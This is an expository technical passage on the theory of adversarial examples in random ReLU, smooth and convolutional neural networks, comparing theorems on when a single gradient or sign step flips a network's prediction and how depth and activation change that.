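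The gradient at any input is the same sum as $p$, but includes only the units that are on. In a wide network with a high-dimensional input, $p$ has length about 1, the gradient has length about 0.71, and their dot product is about 0.5. The angle between them is therefore about 45 degrees, so a step along $p$ has about 71% of the effect of a gradient step of the same length.

The same holds for signs. A step along the fixed signs of $p$ has about 71% of the effect of a sign step computed for the particular input, so it must be about 1.4 times as large to have the same effect. In a network with $H$ hidden layers, the product of all the weight matrices replaces $p$, and the percentage falls to about $2^{-H/2}$, or 35% for three hidden layers.

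*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer. Each input in a labelled set has a gradient perturbation that pushes the output away from that input's label. With high probability, a single hyperplane through the origin separates the perturbations for one label from those for the other, because almost every gradient has a positive dot product with $p$. A linear classifier could therefore recover the label from the perturbation alone.

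### Deeper networks and the narrowest layer

Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to any fixed number $H$ of hidden layers. Their Theorem 1.1 requires

$$d_{\min}\ge c_1(\ln d_{\max})^{c_2}\ln(1/\delta),$$

where $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest of the input dimension and the hidden widths. The layers no longer have to shrink. It is enough, for example, that every width is at most a fixed power of every other and that all of them are large. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a gradient step of the length given earlier reverses the output's sign without bringing it closer to zero.

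Their proof splits the change in the gradient into one term for each hidden layer. With two hidden layers, let the diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ record which units are on at $x$, with a 1 for on and a 0 for off, and let $D_1'$ and $D_2'$ do the same at a nearby point $y$. Then

$$\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)=W_3D_2W_2\,(D_1-D_1')\,W_1+W_3\,(D_2-D_2')\,W_2D_1'W_1 .$$

The middle factors of the first and second terms are non-zero only for units that switch in the first and second hidden layers, respectively. The row vector to the left of each middle factor carries the signal from that layer to the output. By the coin-flip argument, its direction is uniformly random, so its length is spread almost evenly over the layer's units. If few units switch, their entries account for only a small part of that length.

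The proof then has to show that only a few units switch in each layer, however the attacker chooses $y$. How many switch depends on the narrowest layer the signal has passed through. Suppose 3,072 inputs feed a hidden layer of 100 units. A step of length 1 is 1.8% of the input's length. The random weight matrix discards most of the input space's dimensions, but an attacker can point the step along one of the directions it stretches most. The weighted sums in the narrow layer then change by about 12% of their total length, and this larger change carries through to later layers. In general, a step of length 1 can cause a relative change of order $1/\sqrt m$ after a layer with $m$ units, if $m$ is smaller than $d$.

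Narrow layers also help the proof in one respect. The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with its dimension, and each new layer's random weights have to behave well at all of them. Each narrow layer maps the region of inputs that an attacker can reach into a lower-dimensional space, so Bartlett and colleagues start a new grid whenever a layer is narrower than the input and all earlier layers. If 3,072 inputs feed layers of 1,000, 2,000, 500 and 800 units, they use one grid for the inputs, one for the layer of 1,000 and one for the layer of 500. Between these bottlenecks, they use Daniely and Schacham's approach for layers that are not much wider than the preceding bottleneck, and Bubeck and colleagues' approach for layers that are much wider.

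The result is a ball around $x$ of radius

$$R=\frac{\sqrt{d_{\min}}}{(H\ln d_{\max})^{80H}}$$

in which the gradient changes by at most order $1/(\ln d_{\max})^H$. Their lower bound on the gradient's length at $x$ doesn't depend on the widths, so the relative change tends to zero, though only as slowly as a power of the logarithm.

No practical network is large enough for this theorem. The proof assumes that $d_{\min}$ is at least $(CH\ln d_{\max})^{240H}$ for some constant $C$. Even with one hidden layer and $C=1$, the input would need about $10^{780}$ coordinates. The theorem establishes what happens in the limit. The evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from simulations and from estimates like the one at the start of this section. The theorem also requires a fixed depth, because very deep random networks can behave quite differently.

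### From the gradient step to the sign step

All these theorems are about gradient steps, but the one-step results also imply that a sign step works, because the bounds on the change in the gradient hold for every direction in the ball. The sign step only has to be short enough to stay inside the ball.

A sign step with budget $\epsilon$ has Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt d$. At the critical budget of about $1.25\,|Z|/\sqrt d$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, this length is about $1.25\,|Z|$. It averages 1 regardless of the dimension and is below 2.5 for 95% of networks. The radius of the ball grows with the dimension and the widths, so in a large enough network the ball contains the whole step.

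Let $g=\nabla f(x)$, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most a fraction $\kappa$ of its length within a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. By the inequality at the start of this section, the sign step moves the output toward zero, and possibly past it, by at least

$$\epsilon\|g\|_1-\epsilon\sqrt d\,\kappa\|g\|_2\;\approx\;\epsilon\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2\,(0.80-\kappa).$$

The 0.80 is the share of the gradient step's linear effect that a sign step of the same length keeps. Because the gradient's direction is uniformly random, this share is nearly the same for every network, with a typical deviation of about half a percent at $d=3072$. A gradient step of the same length would move the output by at least $\epsilon\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2(1-\kappa)$. The sign step therefore has less room for error, and a change in the gradient costs it slightly more:

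| Change in the gradient ($\kappa$) | Extra length that guarantees a flip, gradient step | Extra budget that guarantees a flip, sign step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% | 14% |
| 20% | 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% | 101% |

As the dimension and widths grow under the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, $\kappa$ tends to zero and the extra budget disappears. The inequality bounds the error in both directions, so a step with a budget clearly below the critical one does not flip the sign. The earlier formula for the flip probability is therefore exact in the limit for FGSM on random ReLU networks of fixed depth.

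Not every theorem about random networks supports this argument. Daniely and Schacham's bound shows that the gradient stays large but allows its direction to change, so it doesn't control how the output changes over a straight step along the initial gradient or its sign. Montanari and Wu proved that the output is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for a gradient step but not for a sign step, whose direction is about 37 degrees from the gradient.

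For networks of ordinary size, we can estimate $\kappa$ by extending the earlier calculation to a step that depends on the weights. The sign step lowers a positive output partly by pushing down the sums of units with positive output weights, so it turns off more of those units than a random step would. For one hidden layer of ReLUs and a sign step of length 1, this gives:

| Input dimension | Hidden units | Share of units that switch | Change in the gradient |
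|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 12% |
| 3,072 | 100,000 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 150,528 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Raising only the dimension or only the width hardly helps, because the smaller of the two limits how stable the gradient is.

By the same calculation, the output's actual movement differs from the linear prediction by less than 1% in every row of the table, a much smaller error than you might expect from these percentages. A unit that switches has a weighted sum close to zero before and after the step, so it contributes almost nothing to the output. Most of the change in the gradient is also perpendicular to the step, so it doesn't affect how far the output moves.

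## Networks of any width, and convolutional networks

Proofs that rely on a grid of test points fail when a network's width grows exponentially with the input dimension. Bubeck and colleagues need a finer grid for a wider network, which weakens their bound on how much the gradient can change. With $e^d$ hidden units, the bound for a step of length 1 is as large as the gradient itself, so it no longer rules out a complete change.

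For a small colour image with $d=3072$, $e^d$ has more than 1,300 digits, and nobody will ever build a network that wide. But theorists often study the limit of infinite width, where a random network becomes a Gaussian process, and any finite bound on width excludes that limit.

Montanari and Wu called the restrictions on width "somewhat puzzling", because they seemed to suggest that exponentially wide networks might be more robust than narrower ones. Nothing else about these networks changes at that width, since the typical sizes of the output and the gradient don't depend on width. For networks with one hidden layer, linearised around their starting weights, the error on new data approaches that of the infinite-width limit once the parameters outnumber the training examples, which happens at a far smaller width.

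Montanari and Wu proved that one gradient step flips the prediction however fast the width grows, so the restrictions on width came from the earlier proofs. They first released the work in 2022 and published it in *Mathematical Statistics and Learning* in 2023.

### Splitting the weights

A gradient step moves the input along a single line, so the output only has to be nearly linear along that line. Montanari and Wu therefore gave up on showing that the gradient is stable throughout a ball. But the line depends on the weights, so they couldn't treat it as a fixed direction.

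A technique called Gaussian conditioning avoids this problem. It holds fixed the part of the weights that determines the attack and treats the rest as newly drawn. For example, if two independent Gaussian weights have equal variance, their sum and difference are independent, so fixing the sum leaves the difference as random as before.

Their network with one hidden layer is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\psi(w_i\cdot x),$$

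with activation $\psi$, first-layer weights of variance $1/d$, output weights $a_i$ of variance $1/m$, and an input of length $\sqrt d$. Let $g_i=w_i\cdot x$ be the weighted sum in unit $i$. Each weight vector splits into a part along the input and a part perpendicular to it:

$$w_i=\frac{g_i}{d}\,x+w_i^{\perp}.$$

The two parts are independent because the weights are Gaussian. The output at $x$ and the slope $\psi'(g_i)$ of each unit depend only on the $g_i$ and $a_i$, so the perpendicular parts keep their original distribution when we fix those numbers.

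Now substitute the split into the gradient:

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_i a_i\psi'(g_i)\,w_i=\Big(\frac1d\sum_i a_i\psi'(g_i)g_i\Big)x+\sum_i a_i\psi'(g_i)\,w_i^{\perp}.$$

The last sum combines independent Gaussian vectors with fixed coefficients, so it is also Gaussian. Each of its coordinates has variance close to $\frac1d\sum_i a_i^2\psi'(g_i)^2$. For ReLUs, the coefficient of $x$ is $f(x)/d$. With 3,072 inputs, the part of the gradient along $x$ has a typical length of 0.013, compared with about 0.71 for the perpendicular part.

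The gradient is therefore almost exactly a fresh Gaussian vector. The coin-flip argument gave a similar result for ReLUs, but this calculation also works for other activations.

### How the step changes each unit

Let $\tau$ be the sign of the output. The attack moves the input to $x-\tau s\nabla f(x)$ for some multiple $s$, which changes the weighted sum in unit $i$ by $-\tau s\,w_i\cdot\nabla f(x)$. One term of the gradient is $a_i\psi'(g_i)w_i$, and its dot product with $w_i$ is about $a_i\psi'(g_i)$, since $w_i$ has length close to 1. The other units' weight vectors are unrelated to $w_i$, and their contributions amount to noise. Montanari and Wu show that the new weighted sum is

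$$(1-\mu)\,g_i-\beta\,a_i\psi'(g_i)-\gamma u_i,$$

where the $u_i$ are fresh standard Gaussians, $\mu$ is of order $1/d$, $\beta$ is close to $\tau s$, and $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. (They scale $\beta$ differently.)

The middle term is a push that always works against the current output. Its effect on the output is

$$-\tau s\sum_i a_i^2\psi'(g_i)^2\approx-\tau s\,\mathbb E[\psi'(X)^2],$$

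where $X$ is a standard Gaussian variable. This is the change that the linear prediction gives.

Suppose a ReLU network has 3,072 inputs and a million hidden units, and take $s=1$. The push changes the weighted sum of a typical active unit by about 0.001, while the noise changes it by about 0.013. But the pushes all move the output in the same direction, so together they change it by 0.5. The noise mostly cancels and changes the output by only about 0.009. The output is typically about 0.71.

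The numbers $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on all the weights, so the changes in different units aren't independent and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply. Montanari and Wu instead use a uniform version of that theorem, which controls the random error for all small values of the three numbers at once. The error has to stay small over a three-dimensional region, whereas the earlier grid had $2d$ dimensions, or 6,144 for the small colour image. The number of points needed to cover a three-dimensional region doesn't depend on the input dimension or the width, so the proof needs no upper limit on width.

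### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 2.1 covers networks with one hidden layer. The activation must be continuous, non-constant, and differentiable almost everywhere, and its derivative must be continuous almost everywhere and grow at most polynomially. ReLUs and all the usual smooth activations meet these conditions.

The theorem concerns a fixed input of length $\sqrt d$ as both $d$ and the width $m$ tend to infinity, at any relative speed. For any increasing sequence $\xi_d$ that tends to infinity, however slowly, there are multiples $s_d\le\xi_d$ for which the probability of a flip tends to 1 and the ratio of the step's length to the input's length tends to 0.

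The multiple has to grow because a constant one leaves some networks unflipped. For constant $s$, the proof shows that the flip probability tends to

$$P\big(|z|<s\,\mathbb E[\psi'(X)^2]\big),$$

where $z$ is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $\mathbb E[\psi(X)^2]$. For ReLUs this is $2\Phi(s/\sqrt2)-1$, or 52% for $s=1$ and 97% for $s=3$. The gradient has length $1/\sqrt2$, so a gradient step of length $\ell$ flips a share $2\Phi(\ell)-1$ of wide ReLU networks. The formula for the sign step differs only by the factor of 0.80.

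The uniform central limit theorem doesn't show how quickly the probability approaches its limit. Theorem 4.1 gives an explicit bound for activations whose slope never exceeds some constant $L\ge1$. For a chosen $\xi$ and a step multiple of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}$, the attack fails with probability at most

$$3\xi+C_0\Big(e^{-cd}+\frac{\psi(0)^4+L^4}{m}+2L\big(d^{-1/4}+m^{-1/4}\big)\Big),$$

provided that $d$ is at least of order $\ln(1/\xi)/\xi$ and $m$ is at least a power of $\ln(1/\xi)$. The fourth roots make this a weak bound in practice. For ReLUs and $d=3072$, the term with $d^{-1/4}$ is already 0.27 if $C_0=1$. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 1.6 billion inputs.

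Theorem 5.1 extends the first result to any fixed number of hidden layers. Every width must tend to infinity, but the widths can grow at completely different rates, and each layer can have its own activation. Like Theorem 2.1, it uses a slowly growing step and gives no rate for the flip probability.

Its proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Each weight matrix affects the output and the gradient only through its products with the signal from the input and with the derivatives from the output. Fixing both products leaves the rest of the matrix random. In every layer, the weighted sums after the step are then the sums before it, slightly rescaled, plus a push along the derivatives and a little noise. The push in one layer is at least a positive constant times the push in the layer before, plus a random term whose distribution doesn't depend on the dimensions. A large enough step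 therefore makes the push in the last hidden layer as large as necessary.

### From the gradient step to the sign step

As we saw, near-linearity along the gradient isn't enough for a sign step. There are at least two ways to supply the missing argument.

The first is to condition on the gradient and follow the sign step instead. With the $g_i$ and $a_i$ fixed, the gradient depends on the perpendicular weights only through one combination of them, $\sum_i a_i\psi'(g_i)w_i^\perp$. The signs depend only on the gradient, so the rest of the weights are still random. Montanari and Wu's conditioning lemma explicitly allows a direction chosen this way.

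For a sign step with budget $\epsilon$, the weighted sums again change by a rescaling, a push and noise. Now the noise has size $\gamma\approx\epsilon$, and the push has

$$\beta\approx\frac{\tau\epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1}{\sum_i a_i^2\psi'(g_i)^2}.$$

The pushes, multiplied by the output weights, add up to a change of $-\tau\epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, the linear prediction for FGSM. At a budget of order $1/\sqrt d$, all three changes to a typical unit are small, so the rest of the proof works as before. The earlier formula for the flip probability therefore holds for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, however fast the width grows.

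The same should hold for deeper networks, because the multi-layer proof depends on the attack only through the first layer's weighted sums. Montanari and Wu state neither extension, but they suggest that their technique could help to study other attacks.

The other way is to show that the gradient is stable in every direction. For wide ReLU networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues provide most of the proof. Each first-layer unit defines a hyperplane, the set of inputs where its weighted sum is zero, and the unit switches on or off between two inputs if the hyperplane separates them. Known results on random hyperplanes limit how many can separate any two nearby points. Dirksen and colleagues extend this to deeper layers, using the fact that the layers before them stretch distances by at most a constant factor.

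When the inputs are scaled to length 1, with high probability at most a share $\rho$ of the units in any layer switch on or off between any two inputs less than a constant times $\rho/\sqrt{\ln(1/\rho)}$ apart. For a fixed number of layers, the width must be at least of order $(d/\rho)\ln(1/\rho)$, with no upper limit. An attack of length 1 on an input of length $\sqrt d$ moves the scaled input by only $1/\sqrt d$, so $\rho$ can be small in high dimension. The Jacobian of the hidden layers then changes very little.

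The gradient also depends on the output weights, which the attacker uses to choose the step. The simplest way to account for this is to count every possible pattern of active units, but that again limits the width. Roughly, the logarithm of the width must stay well below $\sqrt d$. Dirksen and colleagues bound the largest gradient at any input with a finer count, based on Dudley's inequality, that treats patterns with nearly the same Jacobian as one. If we apply the same count to changes in the gradient, we find that they are a vanishing fraction of the gradient's length when the dimension is high and the width is a large enough multiple of the dimension. The sign-step result then follows for ReLU networks with any fixed number of equally wide layers.

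### A theorem for convolutional networks

The proofs for fully connected layers don't apply to convolutional layers, because convolutional layers share their weights across positions. Daniely proved in 2025 that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but the distance bound was larger than necessary and the proof gave no way to find them. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single gradient step of constant Euclidean length flips the prediction of such a network with probability at least 0.95.

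In their networks, every layer has the same $S$ positions, and layer $\ell$ has $q_\ell$ numbers, called channels, at each position. The input dimension is therefore $d=Sq_0$. For an image, the positions form a grid whose edges wrap around. A convolutional layer turns its input $h$ into

$$(\Lambda h)(p)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n W_i\,h(p+o_i),$$

where $p$ is a position, the $o_i$ are fixed offsets, and each $W_i$ is a Gaussian matrix that mixes the channels. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has $n=9$ offsets. The network applies $t$ such layers, each followed by an activation, and a final fully connected layer produces a single output.

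The input's entries are at most 1 in absolute value. If most of them aren't close to zero, the input's length is of order $\sqrt d$, so the step's relative length is of order $1/\sqrt d$, as in fully connected networks.

The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability for some constants $a$ and $C$:

1. The output's absolute value is at most $a$.
2. The gradient's length at the input is at least $C$.
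3. The gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$ of the input.

Suppose the output is positive, and take a step of length $2a/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ against the gradient. By the second lemma, the step stays inside the ball covered by the third. The output falls at a rate of at least $\tfrac{2}{3}\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ along the whole step, so it falls by at least $4a/3$. It started at no more than $a$, so it ends at $-a/3$ or lower.

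### Bounding the output, the gradient and its changes

The first lemma bounds how large the output usually is, because a layer can't multiply the mean square of its values by more than the square of the activation's steepest slope.

For the second lemma, Daniely and Mehalel follow one fixed direction through the network and show that no layer shrinks it too much. They assume that $\psi'(r)^2+\psi'(-r)^2\ge2c^2$ for every $r$, so the slope of $\psi$ is at least $c$ in absolute value at $r$ or $-r$. A unit's weights are as likely as their negatives, so each unit has such a slope with probability at least ½. Each unit also has a more than 30% chance of responding to the chosen direction with at least typical strength. On average, at least 15% of units therefore meet both conditions and pass the direction on, and with high probability at least 10% do.

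The channels at one position have independent weights, but different positions share the same weights. The proof therefore applies this argument to each position separately and adds up the probabilities of failure. That sum is small only if the number of channels is at least a large constant times $\ln S$. Averaging over random directions then gives a lower bound on the whole Jacobian, which, combined with the randomness of the output weights, gives a lower bound on the gradient.

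For the third lemma, the derivatives arriving at a layer from the output form one long vector. The step changes the units' slopes, and the resulting change in the gradient involves each derivative multiplied by the change in its unit's slope. Each derivative is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln(Sq_{\max})/(Sq_t)}$, where $q_{\max}$ is the largest number of channels in any layer. The vector of slope changes has at most constant Euclidean length, because the activation has a bounded second derivative and the layers stretch the step by at most a constant factor. The length of the vector of these products is therefore at most a constant times the largest derivative, which tends to zero as $S$ grows.

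### Splitting a convolution into frequencies

The last argument requires an upper bound on the largest singular value of a random convolution, which is the most it can stretch any input. The usual proof for a random matrix covers the unit sphere with a grid and checks every point. Here the sphere lies in $Sq$ dimensions, where $q$ is now the number of input channels, so the number of grid points is exponential in $Sq$. The filter contains far fewer than $Sq$ random numbers, so the probability of failure at each point is too large to rule out a failure somewhere on the grid.

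Daniely and Mehalel avoid this with a Fourier decomposition. A convolution treats all positions alike, so it turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of the same frequency. Take four positions in a ring, one channel, and the convolution that replaces each value $h(p)$ by $0.6\,h(p)+0.8\,h(p+1)$. It acts on each frequency as follows:

| Pattern around the ring | Factor by which its length changes |
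|---|---|
| Constant: $1,1,1,1$ | $0.6+0.8=1.4$ |
| One full wave: $1,0,-1,0$, or the same pattern shifted | $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1$ |
| Alternating: $1,-1,1,-1$ | $0.8-0.6=0.2$ |

This convolution can therefore stretch an input by a maximum factor of 1.4, and finding that maximum only required a separate calculation for each frequency.

With $q$ channels, each frequency has a space of at most $2q$ dimensions. An ordinary grid works there, with a failure probability of at most $0.01/S$. There are at most $S$ frequencies, so the bound holds for all of them with probability at least 0.99. The proof gives singular values between 0.05 and 30 if the number of channels falls steeply from one layer to the next. The flip theorem needs only the upper bound, which holds even if the number of channels doubles.

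### Limits of the convolutional theorem

The activation must have a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLUs but allows smooth versions of them. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLUs. The theorem also assumes that the depth is constant, that the number of channels doesn't grow too quickly between layers, and that no layer has more channels than positions. Every layer must have the same positions, so the theorem doesn't cover pooling or filters that skip positions.

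Ordinary images don't meet these conditions. The theorem requires at least a constant times $\ln S$ input channels, whereas a colour image has three at any resolution. For a 32 by 32 image and three convolutional layers, reducing one term in the failure probability to 1% takes about 2,700 channels per layer, but the theorem allows at most 1,024.

The constant length of the step can also be very large. For three convolutional layers with the activation $\ln(1+e^r)-\ln2$, a smooth version of the ReLU, the proof allows for a step of length up to 1.2 million. An input would need more than a trillion coordinates just to be that long. As with the fully connected theorems, the result describes how the step scales but greatly overestimates the constant.

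The 95% figure is a lower bound on the attack's probability of success. The proof allows a 1% chance of failure for each of four events and another 1% for smaller terms. Allowing a longer step would raise the bound.

### The sign step in convolutional networks

The third lemma covers every direction, so the proof for the sign step needs only one more fact, that the gradient isn't concentrated on a few coordinates. More exactly, the sum of its entries' absolute values must grow like $\sqrt d$, which a lower bound on its Euclidean length doesn't ensure.

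The required spread follows from other bounds in the same proof. With the convolutional layers fixed, each derivative is a Gaussian variable whose standard deviation $\sigma_j$ depends on the input coordinate $j$. The limit on stretching gives $\sigma_j\le K/\sqrt{Sq_t}$ for some constant $K$. The lower bound on the Jacobian gives $\sum_j\sigma_j^2\ge\kappa$ for some constant $\kappa>0$. Together they imply

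$$\sum_j\sigma_j\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\max_j\sigma_j}\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa}{K}\sqrt{Sq_t}.$$

The average absolute value of each derivative is $0.80\,\sigma_j$, so the sum of the absolute values is at least of order $\sqrt{Sq_t}$ with high probability. If the number of channels in the last convolutional layer is at least a fixed fraction of the number in the input, this bound is of order $\sqrt d$, and a sign step with a budget of order $1/\sqrt d$ also flips the prediction. Daniely and Mehalel don't state this result, and the constants are again too large to predict the budget for a real network.

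### The single-step theorems compared

These theorems all concern a gradient step. The "Step" column also shows what is needed to extend them to a sign step. Here $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are chosen failure probabilities.

| Theorem | Architecture and depth | Width | Activation | Step | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Fully connected, one hidden layer | At least order $\ln^3(1/\gamma)$; logarithm well below $d$ | Smooth | Gradient; sign step follows from the same bounds | At least $1-\gamma$ |
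| Bubeck and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Fully connected, one hidden layer | From a power of $\ln d$ to roughly $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | ReLU | Gradient; sign step follows from the same bounds | At least $1-\gamma$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues, Theorem 1.1 | Fully connected, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | Gradient; sign step follows from the same bounds | At least $1-\delta$ |
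| Montanari and Wu, Theorem 2.1 | Fully connected, one hidden layer | Any growing width | Slope grows no faster than a power | Gradient; sign step needs a modified proof | Tends to 1, no rate |
| Montanari and Wu, Theorem 4.1 | Fully connected, one hidden layer | Above a minimum, no upper limit | Bounded slope | Gradient; sign step needs a modified proof | Explicit bound with errors of order $d^{-1/4}$ and $m^{-1/4}$ |
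| Montanari and Wu, Theorem 5.1 | Fully connected, fixed depth | Any growing widths | Slope grows no faster than a power | Gradient; sign step needs a modified proof | Tends to 1, no rate |
| Daniely and Mehalel, Theorem 3.1 | Convolutional, constant depth | Channels at least order $\ln S$, at most $S$, with limited growth between layers | Smooth, bounded first and second derivatives | Gradient; sign step also needs enough channels in the last layer | At least 0.95 |

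## How depth, activation and input scale change the result

The one-step theorems hold the number of layers fixed while the dimension grows. If the depth grows too, a random ReLU network can become so nearly constant that every input gets the same prediction. Bartlett and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3.1. Take a large enough input dimension $d$ and a network with $H\ge d^3$ hidden layers, all of the same width, which must lie between $(Hd)^{20}$ and $e^{\sqrt H}$. With probability at least 0.9,

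$$\frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{|f(x)|}\le C\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{d}}\qquad\text{for all inputs } x,y \text{ of length } 1.$$

Once the right-hand side is below 1, $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ must have the same sign. Rescaling an input only rescales the output, so $f$ has the same sign at all non-zero inputs, and no attack of any size can flip the prediction. Most of the 10% allowance is for networks whose nearly constant output is close to zero.

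For a small colour image with $d=3072$, the theorem would need 29 billion hidden layers of at least $10^{279}$ units each. It proves that a flip theorem needs some limit on depth, but it doesn't establish what that limit is. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity falls as depth grows from a fixed number of layers to $d^3$.

### Why the output becomes constant

Each ReLU layer pulls its inputs closer together. The map $\Psi$ given earlier for correlations can also be written for the angle $\theta$ between two inputs. In a wide network, the angle $\theta'$ after one layer satisfies

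$$\cos\theta'=\cos\theta+\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The last term is positive for every angle above zero, so the angle always shrinks. It shrinks because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives any two output vectors a common positive part. Even an input and its opposite are only 90 degrees apart after one layer.

The outputs of a wide network at two inputs are jointly Gaussian, and they have opposite signs with a probability equal to the final angle divided by 180 degrees. For two inputs that start at right angles:

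| Hidden layers | Angle | Chance of opposite predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 1 | 71° | 40% |
| 2 | 60° | 34% |
| 5 | 43° | 24% |
| 10 | 29° | 16% |
| 30 | 14° | 8% |
| 100 | 5° | 3% |

The convergence is slow. For small angles the map is approximately $\theta'=\theta-\theta^2/(3\pi)$, so a distance $r$ between two signals of length 1 shrinks by a factor of about $1-r/9.4$ per layer. When the number of layers $H$ is large, the final angle is about $9.4/H$ radians. The proof of Theorem 3.1 guarantees a factor of only $1-r/2000$, which is one reason it needs so many layers.

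### When one step starts to fail

The gradient at a fixed input has the same typical length at every depth, so the linear prediction is still that a step of length about 1 flips the sign. Yet the output of a very deep network hardly varies, because it consists of a large constant plus small, rapid variations. These variations make the gradient as steep as in a shallower network, but the slope continues for a shorter distance.

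Iterating the approximate map gives the angle after $H$ layers:

$$\theta_H\approx\frac{\theta}{1+H\theta/(3\pi)}.$$

Angles well below $9.4/H$ radians pass through almost unchanged, while much larger ones all end up near $9.4/H$. A sign step with budget $\epsilon$ turns the input by about $\epsilon$ radians. In the infinite-width limit, the network is a Gaussian process, and its covariance determines the average effect of a step computed from the gradient. The sign step moves the output toward zero by about

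$$\frac{0.80\sqrt d\,\epsilon}{\big(1+H\epsilon/(3\pi)\big)^3}$$

times the output's typical size. The numerator is the linear prediction. The movement is greatest at $\epsilon\approx4.7/H$, where it equals about $1.1\sqrt d/H$, and a longer step moves the output less. No published theorem states this formula, which follows from $\Psi$ and assumes that the layers are far wider than the network is deep. It gives these figures:

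| Hidden layers | Budget that flips half, $d=3072$ | Most that any budget flips, $d=3072$ | Budget that flips half, $d=150{,}528$ | Most that any budget flips, $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | nearly all | 0.0022 | nearly all |
| 10 | 0.016 | nearly all | 0.0022 | nearly all |
| 50 | 0.021 | 78% | 0.0023 | nearly all |
| 100 | none | 46% | 0.0023 | nearly all |
| 1,000 | none | 5% | none | 33% |

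Depth therefore starts to matter when $H$ is comparable to $\sqrt d$, well below $d^3$. The simulations by Bubeck and colleagues fit this pattern, since deeper networks needed a higher input dimension before one step always flipped the prediction.

### Subtracting the constant part

Montanari and Wu point out that the network in Theorem 3.1 is a special case because its output has the same sign for every input. (They describe its depth as exponential in $d$, but $d^3$ layers are enough.) They call a network balanced if each sign occurs on a substantial share of inputs. A balanced network must have adversarial examples, for geometric reasons that don't depend on its gradient.

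Subtracting a deep ReLU network's average output balances the network. Montanari and Wu leave open whether a single step would flip the balanced network's prediction at great depth. They suspect that a flip becomes less likely as layers are added, because the random function gets rougher.

For very wide ReLU networks without biases, the calculation above suggests that one step still flips the prediction. Subtracting a constant from the output doesn't change the gradient, but in a deep network it reduces the typical output to about $6.7/H$ of its former size. The best sign step can still move the output by $1.1\sqrt d/H$ of that former size, which at $d=3072$ is about nine times the remaining output, whatever the depth. The budget needed also falls, to about 0.001 for 100 hidden layers. Montanari and Wu's doubt could still be right for networks of ordinary width, where the Gaussian-process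 approximation gets worse with depth.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

With other activations, depth can push inputs apart. Suppose that the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ in a layer with $n$ inputs, and that the weighted sums have settled to a steady variance $q$. One layer with activation $\psi$ then multiplies the squared distance between two very close signals by

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\psi'(\sqrt q\,Z)^2\big],$$

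where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Poole and colleagues, who studied deep random networks as dynamical systems in 2016, called a network ordered if $\chi<1$ and chaotic if $\chi>1$. Nearby inputs converge exponentially with depth in an ordered network and separate exponentially in a chaotic one. A ReLU network with weights of variance $2/n$ and no biases has $\chi=1$, exactly on the boundary, which is why its angles shrink so slowly.

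In an ordered network, the gradient shrinks relative to the output by a factor of $\sqrt\chi$ per layer. With $\chi=0.8$ and 20 layers, the sign step needs about nine times the budget. Biases usually supply the constant part of an ordered network's output. Without them, small weights shrink the signals until an S-shaped activation is nearly linear, so depth makes little difference.

For a chaotic example, take the error function, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh, with weights of variance $4/n$ and no biases. If the inputs are scaled so that the signal keeps its size from layer to layer, a wide layer changes a correlation $t$ to

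$$\frac{\arcsin(0.834\,t)}{\arcsin(0.834)},$$

and $\chi$ is about 1.53. The table follows a step that turns an input with 3,072 coordinates by one degree, which corresponds to a budget of 0.017:

| Hidden layers | Angle between the two signals | Flips from a random step | Flips from a sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8° | 5% | nearly all |
| 20 | 48° | 27% | nearly all |
| 30 | 81° | 45% | 65% |
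| 40 | 88° | 49% | 50% |

At 20 layers, the sign step still works even though the gradient's direction changes a lot during the step, because thousands of small contributions add up in the same direction. At 40 layers, the output after the step is almost unrelated to the original output, so the step flips half of the predictions, just as noise does.

Adversarial examples are plentiful in this network, but the one in the gradient's direction is much closer to the input than an ordinary step reaches, so an attacker who always uses an ordinary budget overshoots it. At 40 layers, the gradient is about 5,100 times as long, relative to the output, as in a linear network. This lowers the median budget needed from 0.015 to about 0.000003. A step of that size would still flip the prediction in a wide enough network, which agrees with Montanari and Wu's theorem for general activations at fixed depth.

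### Units that don't respond

Unlike ReLUs, most activations need inputs of a suitable size. Montanari and Wu note that their proof for one hidden layer works for any input length between two fixed multiples of $\sqrt d$.

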